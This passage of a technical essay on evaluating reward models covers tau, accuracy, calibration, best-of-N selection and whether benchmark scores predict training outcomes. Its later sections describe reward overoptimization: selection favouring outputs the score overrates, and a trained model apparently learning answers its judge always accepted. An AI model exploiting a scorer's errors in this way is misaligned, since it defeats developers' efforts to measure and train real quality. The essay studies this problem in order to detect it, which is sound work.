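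None of the three models had trained on these ratings. Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' lead to noise in individual ratings, since a metric that tracks the average opinion can match one person's rating better than another person does. They therefore treat the human reference as a guide rather than an upper limit. The intervals come from a paired bootstrap over images.

A score that exceeds a true ceiling, unlike one that exceeds a human reference, is suspicious. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and tests the classifier against the other. If the classifier beats the ceiling by more than the confidence interval allows, the paper applies a fixed rule and treats the result as a sign of a possible error rather than superhuman performance. The ceiling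 may be too low, test annotations may have leaked into training, or the two calculations may have followed different protocols.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) provide a third measured reference in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*. They used a language model to play students with written profiles and choose between two tutors' answers to a question. To check its choices, two of the authors judged 204 of the same comparisons, using the same profiles and without seeing the model's output. They agreed with each other in 69.6% of comparisons, and the model agreed with one of them in 74.0% and the other in 73.0%.

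On average, the model agreed with an author 3.9 percentage points more often than the authors agreed with each other. The confidence interval is −2.5 to +10.0 points, from a cluster bootstrap over groups of four comparisons that share a student and a question. Because the interval includes zero, the model may not predict an author's choice better than the other author does, but it is unlikely to be much worse.

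The two authors chose the same answer in 142 comparisons, and the model matched it in 119 (84%). In the other 62, any choice agrees with exactly one author, so no model could have averaged more than 85% agreement with the two authors on this sample. If the authors' errors were independent and equally common, a perfect model would be expected to average about 81%. The model and a second language model each averaged 73.5% agreement with the authors, and the two models agreed with each other in 81.4% of comparisons. High agreement between models is weak evidence that both are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

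### Combining accuracy, tau and the interval

A developer can diagnose more with tau and accuracy together than with either alone. The useful comparison is between the measured tau and the tau that accuracy alone implies. If each side wins half the comparisons, no score differences are equal and the margins carry no information, the AUC equals the accuracy and

tau-b = 0.71 × (2 × accuracy − 1).

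A tau-b clearly above this value means that the score's errors tend to have narrow margins. The table lists the likely causes of each pattern and the test that would best separate them:

| Accuracy | Tau | Interval for accuracy | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Above what accuracy implies | Narrow | The score tracks these people's preferences, or the set mixes very easy comparisons with ordinary ones | Recompute both within each source of data, then test on new systems |
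| High | No better than accuracy implies | Narrow | The score makes confident mistakes, or random errors in the verdicts hide what the margins show | Ask more people to judge the errors with the widest margins |
| High | Either | Wide | There are too few comparisons, or too few independent clusters | Add new prompts and systems before interpreting tau |
| Near chance | Above what accuracy implies | Narrow | Most comparisons are close, or a bias towards some systems outweighs small differences in quality | Compute accuracy separately for each system |
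| Near chance | No better than accuracy implies | Narrow | The score misses what these people value, or the people themselves barely agree | Measure a human reference on the same comparisons |
| Near chance | Either | Wide | The sample is too small to tell a weak score from a useless one | Collect more comparisons |

When accuracy is clearly below 0.5, it is usually worth checking whether the file records the losing output as the winner, or whether the score is strongly biased towards systems that people dislike.

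Tau needs its own interval, because a narrow interval for accuracy does not guarantee a narrow one for q. The width of q's interval depends on the number of errors as well as the number of correct comparisons. A score that is right in 95 of 100 comparisons has only five errors whose margins can be compared with those of the correct comparisons.

### An example with familiar and new systems

Suppose a developer tests a score on 1,000 comparisons between familiar systems and 150 between new ones. All the comparisons are independent, and each side wins half of them. The results are:

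| | Familiar systems | New systems |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,000 | 150 |
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 0.72 (0.69–0.75) | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) |
| q (approximate 95% interval) | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) | 0.50 (0.40–0.60) |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Tau-b | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Tau-b implied by accuracy alone | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The accuracy intervals overlap slightly, but this does not mean that the two accuracies could be equal. The comparisons in the two sets are different, so the squares of the standard errors add up:

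standard error of the difference = √(0.014² + 0.040²) = 0.042.

The difference of 0.10 therefore has an interval of about 0.02 to 0.18. The score has almost certainly become less accurate, but the drop could be trivial or large.

The change in the margins is clearer. The fall in q from 0.75 to 0.50 is nearly five times its standard error, whereas the fall in accuracy is only 2.4 times its own. With q at 0.50, the margins are no longer informative. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen a modest decline and might have kept trusting the wide margins.

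If greater human disagreement had lowered accuracy from 0.72 to 0.62 by adding random errors to the verdicts, it would have multiplied both 2 × accuracy − 1 and 2 AUC − 1 by 0.55. Tau-b would then be 0.25 and q would be 0.62, just outside the interval for q. Errors concentrated in close comparisons would probably have left q even higher. A fault in the score, such as a bias towards one of the new systems, therefore seems to explain at least part of the change, but 150 comparisons are too few to settle it.

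The next step would be to have a second person judge the 150 comparisons and, for reference, a sample of the familiar ones. If the two judges agree equally often on both sets, the verdicts are probably not the problem, and the developer should look at accuracy for each system.

### Accuracy by margin

A table or plot of accuracy by margin helps show why tau is high or low. The analyst sorts the comparisons by margin, divides them into groups of equal size and computes the accuracy of each group. If accuracy is the same in every group, q is close to 0.5. The more steeply accuracy rises with margin, the higher q and tau are.

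Kim and colleagues did this for TuneJury's 2,035 held-out comparisons without ties, with 203 comparisons in each group and 208 in the last:

| Margin | Accuracy | Average probability given to the favoured clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.13 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| 0.13–0.26 | 0.567 | 0.550 |
| 0.26–0.40 | 0.660 | 0.580 |
| 0.40–0.56 | 0.655 | 0.617 |
| 0.56–0.73 | 0.640 | 0.655 |
| 0.73–0.95 | 0.714 | 0.697 |
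| 0.95–1.22 | 0.773 | 0.746 |
| 1.22–1.67 | 0.823 | 0.804 |
| 1.67–2.64 | 0.813 | 0.883 |
| 2.64–10.00 | 0.971 | 0.974 |

Accuracy rises from 0.463 at the smallest margins to 0.97 at the largest. With about 200 comparisons per group, most of these accuracies have a confidence interval of plus or minus six or seven percentage points. The accuracy at the smallest margins is therefore consistent with guessing, and the small dips in the rise are probably due to chance.

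We can estimate q from these figures by pairing every correct comparison with every wrong one and counting pairs from the same group as half, which gives about 0.68. If sides are assigned at random, TuneJury's AUC would then be about 0.78 and its tau-b about 0.40, compared with 0.71 and 0.29 if the margins carried no information.

Part of this comes from mixing collections, because most of the comparisons with the widest margins are SongEval's easy ones. Leaving out the group with the widest margins lowers q to about 0.64. The margins are still informative, but a separate table for each collection would better show how informative they are within one.

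The table also gives evidence about how often people's verdicts are wrong. If they had been wrong at random 20% of the time in every comparison, the expected accuracy in every group would be at most 0.80, however good the score. The widest group has an accuracy of 0.97, so errors must be rare there. Any disagreement must be mostly in the other groups, as expected if people disagree about close comparisons.

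On the Music Arena comparisons from February and March 2026, accuracy rose much less with margin, from 51.3% at margins below 0.5 to 62.0% at margins above 1.2. Discarding the comparisons with narrow margins would therefore have recovered only part of the accuracy TuneJury had lost.

Kim and colleagues also cite the votes from April 2026 as a sign that newer comparisons are harder for people. Listeners picked no winner in 35% of the 674 votes, calling both clips bad in 25% and declaring a tie in 10%. But listeners can agree that two clips are both bad, so these votes are only indirect evidence of disagreement. Repeated judgments of the same comparisons would be a more direct test.

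### Calibration

Tau and q depend on whether accuracy rises with the margin. Calibration is about whether the probabilities implied by the score match how often people prefer an output. If the score implies, through the Bradley–Terry formula, a 75% probability that people will prefer an output, they should prefer it about 75% of the time.

A score can have margins that identify the more reliable comparisons but poorly calibrated probabilities, or the reverse. Doubling all of TuneJury's scores would leave accuracy, q and tau unchanged, but in the group with margins from 0.95 to 1.22, the average predicted probability would rise from 0.75 to about 0.90, while accuracy would stay at 0.77. Conversely, a score that gave its favoured output a probability of 0.71 in every comparison, and was right 71% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its margins would all be equal, so they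 could not identify the more reliable comparisons.

Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups, weighted by group size. For TuneJury it is 0.034. With these ten groups, a perfectly calibrated score would average an error of about 0.024 from sampling alone, so TuneJury is well calibrated on familiar data. The clearest exception is at margins between 1.67 and 2.64, where the average probability was 0.88 but accuracy was only 0.81.

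*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, measures accuracy and calibration separately. It enters every comparison in both orders when computing calibration error. If the preferred output were always entered first, the first output would win 100% of the time in every group, and even a well-calibrated score would seem badly underconfident.

TuneJury's calibration failed on the newer systems. A margin above 1.2 implies a probability of at least 0.77, but accuracy at those margins was 0.62 in February and March. The language model that Puech and colleagues used had a similar fault in part of its range. Its AUC for predicting the authors' choices was 0.79 (0.73 to 0.84), so it ranked the comparisons usefully. But when it gave an answer a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the average probability was 0.80 and the authors chose that answer only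 66% of the time.

Dividing the scores by a constant chosen on separate comparisons can correct general overconfidence without changing accuracy or tau, but it cannot restore information that the margins have lost. In the invented example, where q fell to 0.5 on new systems, the best constant would shrink the probabilities towards 0.5, and the score would still not separate reliable verdicts from unreliable ones.

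## Whether the checks predict success in selection and training

Using a score to select outputs or train a model changes which outputs it must rate accurately. A test set contains mostly typical outputs, whereas selection favors those with unusually high scores. An output can score high because it is good or because the score overestimates its quality. A harder search finds more overestimated outputs, and the test set may contain hardly any of these.

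### Choosing the best of N outputs

In best-of-N selection, a model generates N outputs for one input and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. To select the best output, the score has to rank it above each of the others, which takes one correct comparison when N is 2 and three when N is 4. If each comparison is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the score picks the best of four outputs 0.9³ = 73% of the time and the best of 16 only 0.9¹⁵ = 21% of the time. In practice the errors are related, because an output that is scored too low tends to lose several comparisons at once. The figure for four outputs could be anything from 70%, if no two errors ever coincided, to 90%, if they always did.

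A score's accuracy on pairwise comparisons does not determine how well it picks the best output. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on both tasks, using GPT-4's ratings to decide which answers were better. On answers to harmful requests, the reward model ArmoRM and the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro were each right in 66% of comparisons. When they had to rank the best answer above at least two others, ArmoRM succeeded 50% of the time and Gemini 30%. Zhou and colleagues also found that this harder test better predicted how good the selected answers were on other benchmarks.

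Missing the very best output costs little if the chosen one is almost as good. Suppose that score and quality both follow normal distributions and that the score has an accuracy of 0.75 on random comparisons. The correlation r between them then follows from

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which gives r = 0.71. On average, the chosen output's quality is r times what a perfect score would achieve, so this score obtains 71% of the possible gain whether N is 2 or 100.

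That result depends on the score being equally reliable everywhere. Now suppose one output in a hundred has a flaw, such as a phrase repeated over and over, that puts it two standard deviations below average quality. The score ranks these outputs above all the others. Only about 2% of random comparisons contain one, so accuracy falls from 0.750 to 0.736, a change that a test set of 1,000 comparisons could easily miss. The effect on selection is much larger (quality is in standard deviations above the average):

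| N | Average quality without the flaw | Chance that the chosen output is flawed | Average quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 2% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 32 | 1.46 | 28% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | −0.62 |

Using the score to choose from more outputs improves the result at first, then makes it worse. When the score chooses from 100 outputs, its choice is worse on average than one picked at random. If the score rates flawed outputs far above the rest, a table of accuracy by margin is the most likely way to notice them, because these errors would have the widest margins.

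Real scores can behave like this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, on a set of programming problems, many reward models began to select worse answers as the number of candidates grew towards 32. Training can go further than selection because it makes high-scoring outputs more common, including ones the model being trained hardly ever produced before.

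### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues also tested which measures predict the result of training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human comparisons of answers from 20 language models and a second set of answers that software can check for correctness. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

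The language model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and another answer, drawn at random by rank, became the rejected one. The researchers then trained on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models' answers without knowing which model had written them. Their 12,190 votes gave each model a rating:

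| Reward model used | Accuracy on checkable answers | Rating of the trained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.60 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.64 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.61 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (the original model) | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-8B | 0.61 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
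| Skywork-27B | 0.56 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.63 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.61 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The 44-point gap between the best and worst trained models means that people would prefer the best one's answer over the worst one's about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced a language model that was no better than the original.

Accuracy on the human comparisons was the best predictor of these ratings. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 when they judged each reward model by its average accuracy, and 0.80 when they judged it by the prompt categories where it was weaker. They suggest that training exploits any weakness in a reward model.

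However, nine reward models are a small sample. For a correlation of 0.77, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also had many combinations of measure and category to choose from. A single reward model can also have a large effect on a correlation. In the table, the correlation between accuracy on checkable answers and rating falls from about 0.6 to about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B.

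Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations had almost no relation to the ratings. The researchers computed these correlations by ranking the benchmark's 20 language models with each reward model and comparing that ranking with the human one. They did not compute tau between score differences and preferences, so the finding does not test that use of tau as a check.

The ability to rank systems may have predicted so little because a ranking of 20 systems averages over thousands of comparisons, so many individual errors cancel out. Athene-RM-70B matched the human choice in only 67% of comparisons, yet its ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.82. In training, it had to choose among 16 answers from one language model, without such averaging.

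The AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers came closest to testing the rank information in individual scores. It correlated with the ratings more strongly than the other measures did across the sets of checkable problems. This mildly supports using tau, although this AUC compares the scores of single answers, not score differences.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder accuracy test and checked it against both selection and training. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the best averaged 84.1%. That model picked the on-topic answer 98% of the time, but picked the answer that obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", only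 66% of the time.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-N selection well. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven other benchmarks and used 113 reward models to select among them. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average score of the answers selected with it was 0.87. This is much stronger evidence than nine reward models can provide, but weaker than 113 independent models would provide, because the researchers trained many of them as variations on a few designs. The reward models also ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

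Training was harder to predict. The researchers trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the model keeps generating new answers and learns from their scores. Low benchmark results roughly predicted poor training results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced similarly good language models.

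Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results when used in PPO training. This happened when the reward model and the language model came from different starting models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Scores on other benchmarks also failed to predict these results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training method to their own language model instead of using the published reward model directly.

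*R-Align* (2026) later reported weaker correlations, of 0.22 to 0.38, between training results and the accuracy of reward models that write out their reasons. On one of its three benchmarks, all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that would make a strong correlation hard to find. On that same benchmark, a stricter measure that also considered the quality of the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with training results.

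Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark of personal preferences has a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both are higher than the correlations for two older benchmarks. However, all the reported values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the rankings contained only six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

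### Why an accurate score can be a poor teacher

Methods like PPO raise the probability of outputs with above-average scores and lower the probability of the others, with larger changes for scores further from the average. If the outputs a language model usually produces all have nearly the same score, the model has little to learn from, even if the score ranks them exactly as people would.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* makes this argument precise with reward variance, the variance of the scores of outputs that the language model generates for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such outputs. The paper proves that the time needed to improve the model by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

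(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The formula doesn't include accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even then, a score can rank outputs correctly but barely separate the ones a language model usually produces. Suppose a model nearly always produces one of two outputs, scored 0.500 and 0.501, and almost never produces two others, scored 0 and 1. If all four are in the right order, accuracy is 1, but the variance is close to zero. Tau over comparisons can also miss this, because it depends only on order. Another language model that often produces the outputs scored 0 and 1 could learn quickly from the same score.

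In the paper's main experiment, six reward models each trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One had perfect accuracy but deliberately low variance, and it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass over the prompts, the improvement had these correlations with the properties of the reward models:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with improvement |
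|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the data set's outputs | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The values are negative partly because the experiment included the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model, and the paper notes that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. Another reward model, ArmoRM, replaced human judges throughout. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but does not show how often it matters with real human preferences.

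High variance is not enough either. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the simulated human preference did not rise to match. Accuracy also matters more in long training, because a less accurate score eventually stops helping or starts to do harm. For best-of-N selection, variance does not matter, and a perfectly accurate score is always the best choice.

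The same experiments show why the source of the test comparisons matters. One reward model, trained only on the data set's answers, had an accuracy of 0.76 on such answers but 0.59 on answers from the language model it was about to train. Reward models with this pattern gave poor results when used for training.

Some of the same researchers later studied which errors harm training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model that an error has little effect if the language model rarely produces the output concerned, or if the output's score is below average anyway. An error can even help training. Suppose the best output has a true value of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the language model produces the mediocre output far more often than the best one. Training on the true values makes the mediocre output dominant and then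 stalls. A score that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 leads the model to the best output sooner.

Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy so that a wrong verdict no longer counted as an error if the rejected outputs scored below the language model's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy. Its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative.

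### A large judge and a small one

In an experiment with smaller judges, a more accurate score trained a worse model. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, scored answers to science questions against a list of criteria. They used language models of several sizes and, without changing the models, trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representations to predict whether an answer met a criterion. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts.

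On a fixed set of answers, the judge with 8 billion parameters agreed with GPT-4o slightly better than the one with 1.7 billion. Their macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, was 0.864 and 0.835. Each judge then trained a copy of the same language model. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question (four in this case) and compares their scores. GPT-4o graded the trained models on 100 new questions:

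| Judge used for training | Final grade (95% interval) | Average standard deviation of scores within a group |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.232 (0.170–0.301) | – |
| 1.7 billion, classifier | 0.643 (0.573–0.708) | 0.032 |
| 8 billion, classifier | 0.506 (0.432–0.575) | 0.0005 |
| 8 billion, written verdicts | 0.594 (0.523–0.662) | 0.102 |

The larger classifier scored every answer in the sampled groups above 0.95, so it hardly distinguished good answers from bad ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that this may explain the poorer result, an explanation that would fit the theory of reward variance.

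The evidence for that explanation is weak. The standard deviations come from only eight groups per judge, late in training, so the nearly constant scores could be a result of training as well as a cause of its failure. The language model may have learned to write answers that the judge always accepted. One of its answers repeated a stray fragment of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it a grade of 0. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation within each group, which would magnify tiny differences, so the remaining differences may have been mostly noise. The judge that wrote out its verdicts had the most varied scores, but the model trained with it was not the best.

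Each classifier was also used to train only one model, so some of the gap between 0.643 and 0.506 may be due to the random seed. Members of the research team compared answers from the original model and the one trained with the smaller classifier, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's answer in 72 of 100 cases and the original's in 6. This confirms that the smaller classifier was useful, but nobody compared the two trained models with each other in this way.

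### TuneJury under optimisation

Kim and colleagues used TuneJury in three ways. In best-of-N selection with four music generators, the average score of the chosen clip kept rising up to an N of 32, though by less with each doubling. This average could not have fallen, because the highest of 32 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 16. Three measures of distance from a set of 706 reference tracks gave conflicting results on whether the chosen clips were becoming more like ordinary music.

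The second use adjusts the random noise from which a generator starts, in whatever direction raises the score. The third generates 900 clips, keeps the 90 with the highest scores and trains the generator further on those. The table gives one of the distance measures, on which lower values are closer to the reference music:

| Use and generator | Average score, before and after | Distance, before and after |
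|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the noise, SAO-small | 0.16, 0.40 | 1.07, 1.57 |
| Adjusting the noise, TangoFlux | −0.98, 0.58 | 4.26, 2.05 |
| Further training, FluxAudio-S, low learning rate | −0.26, −0.10 | 1.76, 2.05 |
| Further training, FluxAudio-S, middle learning rate | −0.26, 0.11 | 1.76, 2.04 |
| Further training, FluxAudio-S, high learning rate | −0.26, 0.15 | 1.76, 2.43 |

The score rose in every row, but the music moved closer to the reference tracks only for TangoFlux, which started with by far the lowest score and the greatest distance from those tracks. Perhaps raising a very low score mostly removes obvious faults, while raising a better one relies more on the score's errors. Two generators are too few to establish this, and the SAO-small result comes from only 30 prompts. Repeating the further training at the low learning rate did not help, and by the third round even TuneJury's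 score had fallen below its starting point.

Kim and colleagues interpret higher scores together with greater distance from the reference tracks as evidence that TuneJury captures a real preference, since random noise would not produce both. But a score that rewarded something irrelevant, such as loudness, could also produce both. The distance does not show whether TuneJury captures preference, because listeners may like music that differs from the reference tracks.

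No one collected new human ratings of the optimised clips, so these results show that developers can raise TuneJury's score but not whether listeners prefer the music. If score differences still corresponded to the same preference rates after optimisation, a gain of 1.56, the average for TangoFlux, would mean that listeners prefer the new clip about 83% of the time. The gain of 0.42 for FluxAudio-S at the high learning rate would mean about 60%. A listening test could check these predictions.
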